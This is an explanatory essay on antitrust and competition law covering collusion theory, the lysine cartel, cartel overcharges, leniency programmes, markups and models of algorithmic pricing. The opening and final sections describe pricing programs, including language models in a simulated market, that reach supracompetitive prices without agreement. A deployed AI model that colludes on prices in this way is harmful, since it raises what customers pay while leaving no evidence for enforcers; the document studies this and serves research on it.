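# Competition and antitrust law as checks on firms, and the evidence that pricing algorithms collude

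## How competition limits a firm, and how collusion removes the limit

Antitrust law and competition between firms are two of the ways societies limit what a business can take from the public. Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, prohibits price-fixing, monopolisation and harmful mergers. Both checks developed in markets where people set the prices. Software now sets many prices, and in simulations some programs instructed only to maximise profit have settled on high prices without any agreement between their owners. How serious this is depends on how the two checks work and which limits on firms such a program would remove.

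A firm pursues profit, which is not what the public wants from it. A bakery that could double the price of its bread without losing customers would earn more by doing so, but nobody else would benefit. It mostly can't, because its customers can buy from another baker. If every baker in town charges too much, someone can open a new bakery, though entering a market takes time and money, and in some trades a licence or a patent.

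The law protects both of these exits. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation and "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago narrowed the ban on restraints to unreasonable ones, according to the guide published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce these laws. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se, meaning that a court need not ask whether it did harm. For most other agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law*, courts look at the firm's market power and the effect on competition. The Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the FTC notes that since 1976 companies planning a large merger have had to tell the government in advance. None of these rules makes a high price in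 itself an offence, and the ban on price-fixing applies only where there is an agreement.

### A market with four sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put language models in charge of four sellers in a small artificial market, adapted from a two-seller version that economists had built to study learning programs. It is a convenient place to see what the freedom to leave is worth. Each seller offers one product of quality 2. Its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is 1. In every round the sellers choose prices at the same moment, and the customers divide themselves up by a formula known as logit demand:

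$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}$$

*q* is the share of all potential customers who buy from seller *i*, and *p* is a price. The lone 1 in the denominator represents the outside option, buying nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, or how much customers care about differences between the products other than price. If it were smaller, a small price gap would lead more customers to switch. A seller's profit is its margin times its share, (*p* − 1) × *q*.

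Suppose each seller sets the price that maximizes its profit, given what the others charge. Calculus shows that its margin is then 0.25 / (1 − *q*). With four equal sellers, each charges 1.33, has a share of just under a quarter, and earns a profit of 0.0815. No seller can gain by changing its price alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price for a single round. It is above marginal cost because the products differ, so a seller who charges slightly more keeps some of its customers. The competitive price falls to marginal cost only when the products are identical.

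If one owner buys all four sellers, the rule for the margin keeps its form, but the share in it becomes the owner's combined share, and the price rises from 1.33 to 2.05. This is the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' combined profit, and it earns 0.2011 per product. The price rises because the common owner doesn't lose a sale when a customer switches from one brand to another, as an independent seller would. The owner loses sales only when people give up on the product altogether. Fewer than 2 customers in 100 do that at 1.33, and nearly 24 do at 2.05. By the usual measure of consumer benefit for this kind of demand, the price rise costs the public 0.66 per potential customer and brings the sellers 0.48, a net loss of 0.18.

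Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above the competitive level without losing so many customers that the higher price becomes unprofitable. The four sellers in this market have a great deal of market power if they act together, but a single seller acting alone has none. If one seller raised its price to 2.05 while the other three stayed at 1.33, its market share would drop below 2 per cent and its profit would fall from 0.08 to 0.02.

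Firms collude when they act as one without merging. In explicit collusion, rivals communicate and agree to keep prices high, and a group that does so is a cartel. In tacit collusion, they do not communicate, and each keeps its price high because it expects the others to punish a cut. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, remark that "tacit coordination" might be the better name for lawyers, since it need not involve collusion in the legal sense. The customer pays the same price, 2.05, under either form of collusion.

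### The temptation to cut, and the patience that resists it

Collusion gives each seller a reason to undercut the others. If all of them charge 2.05, a seller that cuts its price to 2.00 raises its profit from 0.201 to 0.226. The most profitable cut is to about 1.60, which gives the seller 59 per cent of the market until the others react.

| Prices | Profit per firm | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
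| All four at 1.33 (competitive) | 0.0815 | 1.7% |
| All four at 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.2011 | 23.7% |
| One at 1.60, three at 2.05 | 0.355 for the cutter, 0.101 for each rival | 11.9% |

If sellers competed only once, each would reason this way and collusion would break down. But sellers compete repeatedly, so later punishment can outweigh the immediate gain from cutting the price. Under the simplest punishment, which Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) call the grim trigger in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, everyone charges the high price until someone departs from it, and then everyone charges the competitive price forever.

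Whether the threat works depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. Economists express this with a discount factor, written δ, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much next period's profit is worth relative to this period's. A seller who keeps to the high price earns the collusive profit πᶜ in every round. One who cuts earns the deviation profit πᴰ once and the competitive profit πᴺ from then on. Sticking to the high price pays if

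$$\frac{\pi^{C}}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^{D} + \frac{\delta\,\pi^{N}}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and gathering the terms in δ gives the patience condition:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{C}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{N}} = \frac{0.3551-0.2011}{0.3551-0.0815} \approx 0.56$$

A seller with a discount factor of 0.5 should cheat, because cutting its price is worth 0.44 in total and keeping the collusive price is worth 0.40. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should keep the collusive price, which is then worth 2.01, compared with 1.09 for cutting.

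A threshold of 0.56 is very low. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that for a firm that can borrow freely and faces no risk, the discount factor is 1 / (1 + interest rate). Cheating would therefore be profitable for the four sellers only if the interest rate exceeded about 78 per cent per round, and a round may be a week or a day. Managers are less patient than the interest rate implies if they expect to leave or if the market may not last. Even so, impatience seems unlikely to be what keeps most markets competitive.

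A threat also has to be one the sellers would carry out. They would revert to the competitive price, because once everybody expects 1.33, charging 1.33 is each seller's best move. Harsher punishments, such as a temporary price war that pushes profits below the competitive level, can sustain higher prices. But they also hurt the sellers who carry them out, so the threat is believable only if those sellers get some later reward.

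The general result is called the folk theorem. If the players in a repeated game are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force it down to can last as an equilibrium. The monopoly price is such an outcome, and so is every price between 1.33 and 2.05. But competing forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. The theorem establishes that collusion is possible but does not predict whether it will happen, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory has little to offer on how an industry arrives at one equilibrium rather than another. To collude, four sellers who never speak would have to come to expect the same price and the same punishment. Experiments with pricing programs are informative partly because they show which equilibrium a given program actually reaches.

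### Many firms, hidden prices and slow detection

In the textbook case, *n* firms sell identical products at the same cost. A firm that undercuts the others by a penny takes the whole market, so its deviation profit is the entire collusive profit. It earns one *n*th of that under collusion and nothing under competition. The patience condition then gives a threshold discount factor of 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.90 for ten. The threshold rises with the number of firms because each firm earns a smaller share of the collusive profit and has more customers to gain by undercutting. The threshold in the logit market also rises with the number of firms but is lower, at 0.39 for two and 0.56 for four.

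Entry reduces the profit from collusion and also weakens the threat of a price war that deters cheating, because a firm has less to lose from a price war if the high profits were likely to end anyway. In the two-firm textbook case, Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that in any later round an outsider may enter and force the price down to cost. If the odds of this are even, the threshold for sustaining collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

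Taken alone, these numbers overstate how easily firms can collude. Ten firms with a threshold of 0.90 could hold the monopoly price at any interest rate below about 11 per cent per round, yet ten-firm markets with stable monopoly prices are uncommon. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, supplied most of the missing explanation. He assumed that the sellers in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, wish to collude, and he asked what prevents them. His answer was that they lack information about each other's prices. A seller can cut its price in secret, and the threat of punishment does little to deter it if its rivals are unlikely to find out.

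*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares a colluding firm to someone playing dice against a possible cheat. Losing 20 rounds out of 50 when 15 losses are expected could be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 could not. A colluding firm that loses customers likewise needs time to tell whether a rival is cheating on the agreement, and a rival that is cheating keeps its gains in the meantime. The article calls the theory a central pillar of merger policy in most antitrust regimes.

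If a rival has only a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one secret discount, a seller who gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being found out, and one who gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler therefore expected collusion to hold against small buyers and to fail against large ones, who can get a secret discount in a single deal. He expected it to work poorly where the main buyers keep changing, as in construction, because sellers can't tell whether a rival's customer is new or was lured away from another seller. He expected it to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because the cartel's members can then see who has undercut the agreed price.

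The number of sellers matters in this account too, but for a different reason. Stigler considered a market of ten firms and 100 regular buyers, each with a 90 per cent chance of returning to its usual supplier. A secret price-cutter could take extra business worth 5.4 per cent of its own average sales from any one rival before that rival had grounds for suspicion, or about 50 per cent from all nine rivals together. If the nine pooled their information, the total would fall to about 29 per cent, so customers here are protected as much by sellers not sharing information as by the number of sellers.

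His own evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. In 1939, newspaper advertising rates were about 5 per cent above average in American cities with one evening paper and about 5 per cent below average in cities with two. Among Midwestern radio stations in 1961, advertising rates were about 5 per cent lower in counties with twice as many stations, but this estimate was not clearly different from zero. Both results fit a theory in which the number of rivals is only one influence among several, but they would also fit many other theories.

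Slower detection means firms must be more patient to sustain collusion. If a cheat in the four-seller logit market gets ten rounds at 1.60 before the others respond, the patience threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.94. By the same logic, Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is easier when firms can change their prices more often, because they can retaliate sooner. They note that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Bulk buying made each contract worth more and delayed the next chance to punish a cheat.

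Sellers who cannot enforce a high price can agree on a lower one. Stigler noted that a conspiracy with weak enforcement has to keep its prices close to the competitive level, and the logit market supports this. If the four sellers agree on a price of 1.60 instead of 2.05, a seller that cheats can raise its profit from 0.143 to at most 0.164, and a discount factor of 0.26 is enough to deter it. Buyers can therefore pay well over the competitive price even in a market where sellers could not sustain the full monopoly price.

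*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) turns the information problem into an equilibrium model. Firms choose how much to produce, and each sees the market price but not the others' output. Demand varies randomly, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or only that demand was weak. The firms settle on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm limits its output to its share of the monopoly level. When the price falls below it, all of them produce the competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then return to colluding.

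In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that the low price came from weak demand, but they all join the price war anyway, because otherwise a firm could safely overproduce next time. Recurrent price wars can therefore occur in a market where collusion is successful. Green and Porter used this point to challenge a common argument against intervention, which holds that such wars show competition defeating one attempted cartel after another. They also thought that a scheme this intricate would most naturally start from an explicit agreement, though they allowed that a tacit one was logically possible.

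Colluding firms earn less when they cannot see each other's prices. Ivaldi and colleagues set out a simple model with two firms, in which demand disappears entirely in some rounds and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no demand in one round out of five, a price war of two rounds is enough to deter cheating, and the firms keep about three quarters of what they would earn if they could see each other's prices. If demand disappears in two rounds out of five, the price war has to last eight rounds and the firms keep about a third. If it disappears more than half the time, no price war is long enough to deter cheating, so collusion is impossible whatever the discount factor.

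Firms can partly overcome these obstacles by talking to each other. Davies and Olczak found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very unequal size, which differs markedly from the pattern in experiments on tacit collusion. This suggests that groups too large or too unequal to collude tacitly can still do so by talking. Davies and Olczak warn that the evidence is indirect. It also excludes cartels that were never caught.

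### The collusion index

Researchers who compare markets need a common scale, because a profit of 0.15 means nothing by itself. The one that most studies of pricing algorithms use is the collusion index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

The index is 0 under competition and 1 when the firms earn the full monopoly profit. In the four-seller market the denominator is 0.2011 − 0.0815, or about 0.12. If all four charge 1.60, each earns 0.143 and the index is 0.51. That price is only 37 per cent of the way from the competitive price of 1.33 to the monopoly price of 2.05. The index therefore does not measure how far prices have risen, because profit climbs steeply with the first price increases and flattens out near the monopoly price.

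The index also misleads when prices rise above the monopoly price, because it is based on profit. If all four sellers charged 2.70, twice the competitive price, so many customers would stop buying that profit would drop back to 0.083 and the index to 0.01, almost the same as under competition. Lee therefore reports a second index based on prices, and counts markets that settle above the monopoly price separately from competitive ones.

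## How well competition and antitrust law have restrained firms run by people

Theory shows that collusion can last, but not how often it happens, what it costs or who stops it. The record is unusually full for lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, because the FBI secretly taped a cartel of its producers in the 1990s. One producer's lysine is as good as another's, so buyers choose almost entirely on price.

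### The lysine cartel

Until 1991 three Japanese and Korean companies, led by Ajinomoto of Tokyo, made all the world's lysine. According to Judge Kanne's appeal court opinion in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000), they sometimes fixed its price, which rose as high as $3.00 a pound. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American crop processor, opened the world's largest lysine plant, and a second Korean company entered the market at about the same time. A price war followed, and the price fell to about 70 cents a pound.

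The low price did not last, because ADM preferred joining the cartel to breaking it. In June 1992 its executives met those of Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko, another of the three older producers, in Mexico City, partly to stay outside the reach of American law. ADM's Terrance Wilson wrote on a blackboard how much the companies were losing by competing, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellee and Cross-Appellant United States of America*. The executives easily agreed to raise the price in steps, but they could not agree on how much each company would sell, because ADM wanted a third of the world market and Ajinomoto thought that was far too much.

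| Period | State of the market | Price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1991 | Three producers, periodic price-fixing | Up to $3.00 |
| Mid-1992 | Price war after two companies enter | About $0.70 |
| Summer 1992 | Agreement on price, none on quantity | $1.05 |
| Spring 1993 | Members underbid one another | Falling |
| Early 1994 | Agreement on price and quantity | $1.20 |

In the fall of 1993, much as Stigler would have predicted, each company had a reason to underbid the agreed price, and the others had to match it or lose the sale. Buyers added to the cartel's problems by claiming they had received lower offers, and the sellers could not easily check these claims. That October Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, told Ajinomoto's Kazutoshi Yamada that ADM would flood the market unless the producers settled on quantities.

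Four lysine producers agreed on sales quotas for 1994. Out of an expected 245,000 tons, Ajinomoto got 84,000, ADM 67,000, Kyowa Hakko 46,000 and the Korean company Miwon 34,000. The cartel set aside the remaining 14,000 tons for the fifth producer, Cheil Jedang, which held out until March and got 17,000. Each company telephoned its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who sent round a table comparing sales with quotas. A company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

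This last rule was the main deterrent to cheating. A member that undercut the others and sold 1,000 tons over its quota would have to buy 1,000 tons from its rivals, and so would keep none of the extra business. In the textbook model, five sellers of an identical product can sustain collusion only if each values next period's profit at least 80% as much as this period's (a discount factor of 0.80). The buy-back rule removes nearly all the profit from cheating, so collusion can last even if sellers care little about future profit. Mimoto testified that with quantities guaranteed, "lowering the price is very silly". The scheme still relied on honest sales reports, and the members never agreed on how to audit them. But prices generally held through 1994, and sales came so close to the quotas that nobody had to buy anything back.

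The FBI learned of the cartel from an informant, not from anyone studying prices. Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's lysine business, was embezzling from the company. To hide this, he invented a story about a saboteur sent by Ajinomoto. ADM's chief executive believed him and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. When an agent asked to tap Whitacre's home telephone and record the next extortion call, Whitacre realized the lie would be exposed. He confessed to the hoax, but not the embezzlement, and offered to inform on the price-fixing. From November 1992 he made more than 120 tapes. The cartel kept meeting until the FBI raided ADM's offices in June 1995, so customers paid its prices for two and a half years while the government gathered proof.

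The other companies, Ajinomoto, Kyowa Hakko and an American subsidiary of the renamed Miwon, along with one executive from each, agreed in August 1996 to plead guilty, pay more than $20 million and cooperate. A prosecutor stated in the Department of Justice's *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million* (1996) that their help was "highly significant" in bringing about ADM's plea that October. ADM's $100 million fine was the largest in any criminal antitrust case up to that time. CNNfn's *ADM to plead guilty* (1996) reports that $70 million was for lysine and $30 million for a parallel cartel in citric acid.

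A jury later convicted Andreas, Wilson and Whitacre. Andreas and Wilson each received two years in prison and a $350,000 fine, and the appeals court held that their terms should have been longer because they had led the conspiracy. Whitacre was already serving nine years for embezzlement, and the judge added to his term. Yamada never stood trial and was still a fugitive in 2000.

Estimates of how much the cartel overcharged its customers depend on what lysine would have sold for without it. The price-war price of 70 cents may have been too low to last, and $3.00 was itself a cartel price. Connor (1997), in *The Global Lysine Price-Fixing Conspiracy of 1992–1995*, put the overcharge at no less than $70 million. The Illinois Legal Times reported another of his estimates, $155 million to $166 million for American buyers alone. Averages over hundreds of cartels need careful reading, because estimates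 for even the best-documented cartel of its time can differ by a factor of two.

### How long cartels last and what they charge

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels across many industries and periods. The average cartel lasted about five years, though many broke up within a year or two and others survived for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but more often the cause was entry by new producers or a change in the market that forced the members to renegotiate. Their *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) studied modern international cartels that the authorities had caught, which had lasted about eight years on average. Cartels with a compensation scheme like the lysine buy-back rule were less likely to break up, while those that punished members for suspected cheating were more likely to, perhaps because a cartel that has to carry out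 its threats is already in difficulty.

Cartels have acted against outside producers that threatened them. *Dominant-Firm Conduct by Cartels* (Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from European Commission decisions. When the leaders of the vitamin cartel found that an American outsider could make more vitamin B2 than they had thought, they contracted to buy half its capacity. Members of the citric acid cartel kept a list of Chinese producers whose customers they would win back at any price. A cartel in carbon and graphite products cut off an outsider's supply of graphite and underbid it everywhere, and a member eventually took it over. Entry still damaged the vitamin C cartel, as Chinese sales helped to bring the price down by about a third by 1995. Grinberg and colleagues argue that outsiders also hurt a cartel because a member that cheats can blame them for the sales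 other members lose.

The largest survey of cartel overcharges, Connor's *Price-Fixing Overcharges* (2018), gathered 674 estimates of long-run overcharges from published studies. The median was 25 per cent overall, 18 per cent for domestic cartels and 32 per cent for international ones. Final verdicts in 24 American cases gave a similar figure, about 21 per cent.

Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, objected that Connor's data points are themselves estimates, made by other people using different methods and with errors of their own. After correcting statistically for these biases, they put both the mean and the median at about 16 per cent. The correction matters most for the mean, which a few very large overcharges had raised to around 50 per cent in one of Connor's earlier surveys. The medians of 16 and 25 per cent are fairly close, and either implies that a typical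 cartel that gets caught has cost its customers a good deal. Both are also well below the 54 per cent by which the monopoly price exceeds the competitive price in the four-seller market of the previous section. Real cartels may be settling for prices they can enforce, though that market is too artificial to be strong evidence of this.

### Leniency, and the cartels nobody finds

All these figures describe discovered cartels. If authorities uncover 100 cartels in a decade, and each cartel has an 80 per cent chance of discovery, there were 125. If the chance is 10 per cent, there were 1,000. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the records of the 100, because those records do not reveal the chance of discovery. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used the durations of indicted cartels to estimate a 13 to 17 per cent chance of being caught in any one year. That estimate applies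 to cartels that were eventually caught, so it is at best an upper limit for cartels in general.

It is also unclear how hidden cartels differ from discovered ones. They may be more profitable, if clumsy cartels with quarrelling members are easier to catch, or milder, if steep price rises attract complaints. Even for discovered cartels, the public record is incomplete. Grinberg and colleagues note that defence lawyers may accept a higher fine in return for a less detailed decision, because the details would help customers sue.

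Leniency programmes offer some indirect evidence about the rest. The American programme, in the form it has had since 1993, spares the first company to report a cartel from criminal prosecution, along with employees who cooperate. A company that expects its partners to keep quiet may do best to keep quiet too. If it suspects that one of them will confess, it has reason to confess first, since the second company to confess may face the full penalties. This can work even if no company trusts the others less than before, as long as each worries that another might.

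Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the timing of cartel discoveries to draw inferences about undiscovered cartels. If a new policy makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump at once, as the authorities catch existing cartels, and then fall below their old level, as fewer cartels remain and fewer form. Miller found both changes in twenty years of American indictments spanning the 1993 leniency reform. He estimates from his model that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59 per cent.

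The rise is hard to explain unless detection improved. The later fall is weaker evidence, because it would also appear if the surviving cartels had learned to hide better. *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged* (Hammond, 2001), a speech by the Justice Department's director of criminal antitrust enforcement, reports that international cartels went to great lengths to avoid meeting in the United States after the lysine case became public. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sees every cartel. *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025) summarizes earlier laboratory work as showing that leniency had the intended effects on cartel formation, discovery and prices.

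### Whether market power has been rising

A firm can also gain the power to raise prices without joining a cartel, by lawfully outgrowing its rivals or buying them. Several studies suggest that American firms have gained a great deal of this market power. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated markups, the ratio of price to marginal cost, for publicly traded companies. The average price was 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 and 61 per cent above it in 2016. The typical firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because firms that already had high markups raised them further and took a larger share of sales.

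No accounts record marginal cost, so the study had to infer it. A firm that minimises its costs buys a flexible input, such as materials, up to the point where the last dollar spent adds as much output as it would anywhere else. It follows that

$$\text{markup} = \frac{\theta}{\text{spending on the input}\,/\,\text{revenue}}$$

where θ is the input's output elasticity, the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 per cent more of the input. If θ is 0.85 and the input takes 70 per cent of revenue, the markup is 1.21. If the input's share falls to 53 per cent while θ stays the same, the markup rises to 1.60. The whole dispute is about the two quantities on the right.

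*Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (Traina, 2018) challenged the spending figure. De Loecker and colleagues counted the cost of goods sold, which leaves out most marketing and management. Companies have shifted their spending towards those items, and when Traina included them, most of the increase in markups disappeared. Defenders of the original estimate reply that head-office costs are largely fixed, so they don't belong in marginal cost, and that profits also rose over the period. Neither side can tell from company accounts how much of this spending varies with output.

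A more basic objection concerns how θ is estimated. Most data sets record a company's revenue but not the quantity it produced, so researchers often estimate how revenue, rather than output, responds to the input. *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the formula then gives a markup of exactly 1, whatever the true markup is. This is because a firm that maximises profit buys an input until the last dollar spent on it brings in a dollar of revenue, which makes the revenue elasticity equal to the input's share of revenue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2022) tested the size of the problem with French data that include prices and quantities. Estimates from revenue got the level of markups wrong but correlated highly with estimates from quantities, so they may still show which firms have higher markups.

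In *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2025) estimated demand for consumer goods in more than 100 categories and, without using production data, calculated the markups that would maximise profit. These rose by about 30 per cent between 2006 and 2019, which supports the claim that markups have increased. But real prices did not rise much. Markups rose mainly because costs fell and companies did not pass on the savings, and partly because shoppers became less sensitive to price.

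Markups have probably risen, though nobody has established by how much. It is less clear that antitrust law has failed, because markups can rise when products become more distinctive or production gets cheaper, as well as when rivalry weakens. In the four-seller market, the price is a third above marginal cost even when every seller competes.

### Whether firms control the enforcer

A law against market power does little good if the firms it governs control how it is applied. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that this is normal and that industries seek regulation. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold up prices, all of which are hard for a cartel to do on its own. A rule that raises everyone's costs by a dollar may be worth millions to a few companies. Those companies will lobby for it, but few voters will take the trouble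 to learn about it to save a dollar. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

ADM and Dwayne Andreas, its long-time head and Michael Andreas's father, gave more than $4 million to national candidates and parties after 1979, and the company benefited greatly from federal support for sugar and ethanol. Even so, the government taped its executives, fined the company what was then a record sum and sent Michael Andreas to prison.

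This may be because antitrust enforcement differs from the regulation that Stigler described. The Civil Aeronautics Board dealt with the same few airlines every year, whereas antitrust prosecutors move between industries, such as lysine and graphite, so no single industry has as much reason to cultivate them. Customers can also sue a cartel themselves, whatever the government decides. Still, successful prosecutions are a biased sample, just as discovered cartels are, because an agency under an industry's influence would bring no case against it. The lysine case shows that capture is not universal, but not how common it is.

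### What enforcement relied on

Where the law did restrain cartels, it relied on four conditions. The first was that a member might defect, because the people in a company have interests that differ from the company's and from each other's. Whitacre informed on ADM to save himself, and he claimed at his sentencing that the Justice Department "would have had no case" without him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Sentenced in Price-Fixing Plot at Archer Daniels*. Leniency programmes encourage defection by offering reduced penalties to members who report their cartel. Grinberg and colleagues expect this offer to appeal most to cartels that have trouble monitoring their members, since those have the least profit to lose.

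Enforcement also needed evidence of an agreement, and human cartels produce it because their members have to talk. In the experiment by Engilbertsson and colleagues, 279 people set prices in markets of three sellers. Groups that did not form a cartel, and so could not discuss prices, priced close to the competitive level. Real cartels also leave written records, even when they try to destroy them. Ajinomoto began destroying documents as soon as it heard of the raids, but Mimoto had overlooked some at his home, including internal reports of the Mexico City and Paris meetings. Rivals who reached the same prices without talking would leave no such evidence, which is why cases about pricing software are harder to bring.

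Penalties must also be large enough to deter. American guidelines start from a fine of 20 per cent of the sales affected. Connor's median overcharge, 25 per cent of the competitive price, is 20 per cent of what customers actually pay, so the starting fine only takes back the gain. If the overcharge is 16 per cent, as Boyer and Kotchoni estimate, the fine is about one and a half times the gain, which would deter a cartel only if its chance of being caught were above about 70 per cent. Damages and upward adjustments increase the amount a company pays. Executives can also be sent to prison, a penalty the company cannot bear for them. Even prosecution does not always deter a company from fixing other prices. Hammond reports that the Swiss drug company Roche carried on with the vitamin cartel while it was pleading guilty to fixing the price of citric acid.

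The basis of a fine matters as well as its size. If a cartel expects to lose a fraction *k* of its revenue, its expected profit at price *p*, unit cost *c* and quantity *q* is

$$(p-c)\,q - k\,p\,q = (1-k)\left(p-\frac{c}{1-k}\right)q$$

so it will price as though its costs were higher, and charge more than an unpunished monopolist would. A fine on the overcharge itself pushes the price down instead. Engilbertsson and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment, where prices were highest under fines on revenue and lowest under fines on the overcharge. The choice made no significant difference to how many cartels formed.

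Finally, enforcement relied on investigators, prosecutors and judges whom the firms did not control. The lysine producers could threaten each other with flooding the market with cheap lysine, placate a member with a larger quota, and deceive their own lawyers and customers, but once the FBI had the tapes, they had no comparable threats or inducements to use on the officials.

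## Theory: why prices may rise when software sets them

The lysine producers had to meet, divide the market and report their sales to one another, and every step left evidence. Pricing software may reach supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive level whatever the cause, without these steps. This could happen through ordinary tacit collusion, but economists and computer scientists have also described four ways prices can rise without a scheme to punish price cuts. These four explanations rest on different assumptions, some much more plausible than others.

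### Fast sellers and slow sellers

Textbook models usually assume that sellers set prices at the same moment, but online retailers set them at different intervals. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two changed prices within the hour, one daily, and two weekly, early on Sunday morning. When a slow retailer changed a price, the fastest ones soon responded. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more.

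A small example shows how a difference in speed can raise prices. Suppose two shops sell competing brands that cost them nothing to supply, and a shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. A single owner of both shops would charge 6 and earn 36 from each.

If one shop reprices every hour and the other once a week, the fast shop can always choose its best reply to the slow shop's price, which is 3 plus a quarter of that price. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price by 1, the fast shop will cut by 0.25 within the hour, so the cut will win fewer customers than if the fast shop's price stayed fixed. Raising its price also loses it fewer customers, because the fast shop follows part of the way. The slow shop therefore does best at 4.29, and the fast shop replies with 4.07. The slow shop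 earns 32.1 and the fast shop 33.2, both more than before, and the fast shop charges less, as in the allergy data.

Economists had largely dismissed models in which one firm moves first, because that firm would want to change its price once it saw its rival's response. A shop whose system updates only on Sundays can't change its price right away. It also has no reason to update as often as its rival, since it would then earn 32 instead of 32.1. Brown and MacKay find more generally that a firm free to choose its speed prefers to be either faster or slower than its rival, so unequal speeds can last.

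Prices can rise further if both shops have fast software that sets each price by a formula from the other's. Suppose each shop charges 2.40 plus half its rival's price. Both prices settle at 4.80, and each shop earns 34.6. Neither shop can gain by switching to another formula, because 4.80 is its best price when its rival charges 2.40 plus half of that price. If each formula passes on a fraction *b* of the rival's price changes, the equilibrium price in this example is 12 / (3 − *b*), which rises from 4 when *b* is 0 towards the monopoly price of 6 as *b* approaches 1. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear formulas can support prices as high as fully collusive prices.

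It is debatable whether such a formula contains a threat. When a rival cuts its price, the formula cuts the shop's price by half as much, which is twice the cut that the shop's immediate interest would justify. This response makes the rival's cut unattractive, but the formula never starts a price war, and it raises the shop's price again as soon as the rival raises its own. Some pairs of formulas never settle. On Amazon, one bookseller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each full round of updates raised both prices by 27 per cent, and the price of a book about flies reached nearly $24 million.

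Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the allergy market and estimated that average prices were 5 per cent higher than they would be under simultaneous pricing. Profits were 10 per cent higher and consumers' benefit 4 per cent lower. These effects are simulated, since nobody observed the same market with all retailers changing prices at the same speed. The price gaps could also have other causes, such as the weekly retailers' customers rarely comparing prices. There is strong evidence that retailers differ in how quickly they change prices, but the conclusion that this raises prices depends on the model.

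### A learner and an optimiser

A program that learns from experience can also end up charging high prices when its rival never reacts to it. In the main model of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), two sellers with no costs offer the same product. The cheaper seller gets the whole market, and they split it if their prices are equal. Buyers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, while the competitive price is close to 0. The first seller uses a standard learning program, and the second looks for the pricing strategy that earns it the most against that program.

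The learning program has a property called no regret. A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price, chosen in hindsight, in every round, with the rival's prices unchanged. With a no-regret program, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. This is a reasonable property to want in pricing software, and many common learning methods have it.

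Suppose the second seller picks a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. A no-regret program will therefore end up charging about 0.5 nearly all the time and earn an average of 0.25 a round. The random seller makes the sale when its price is below 0.5, and earns an average of 0.125 a round. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, while under competition they would pay almost nothing.

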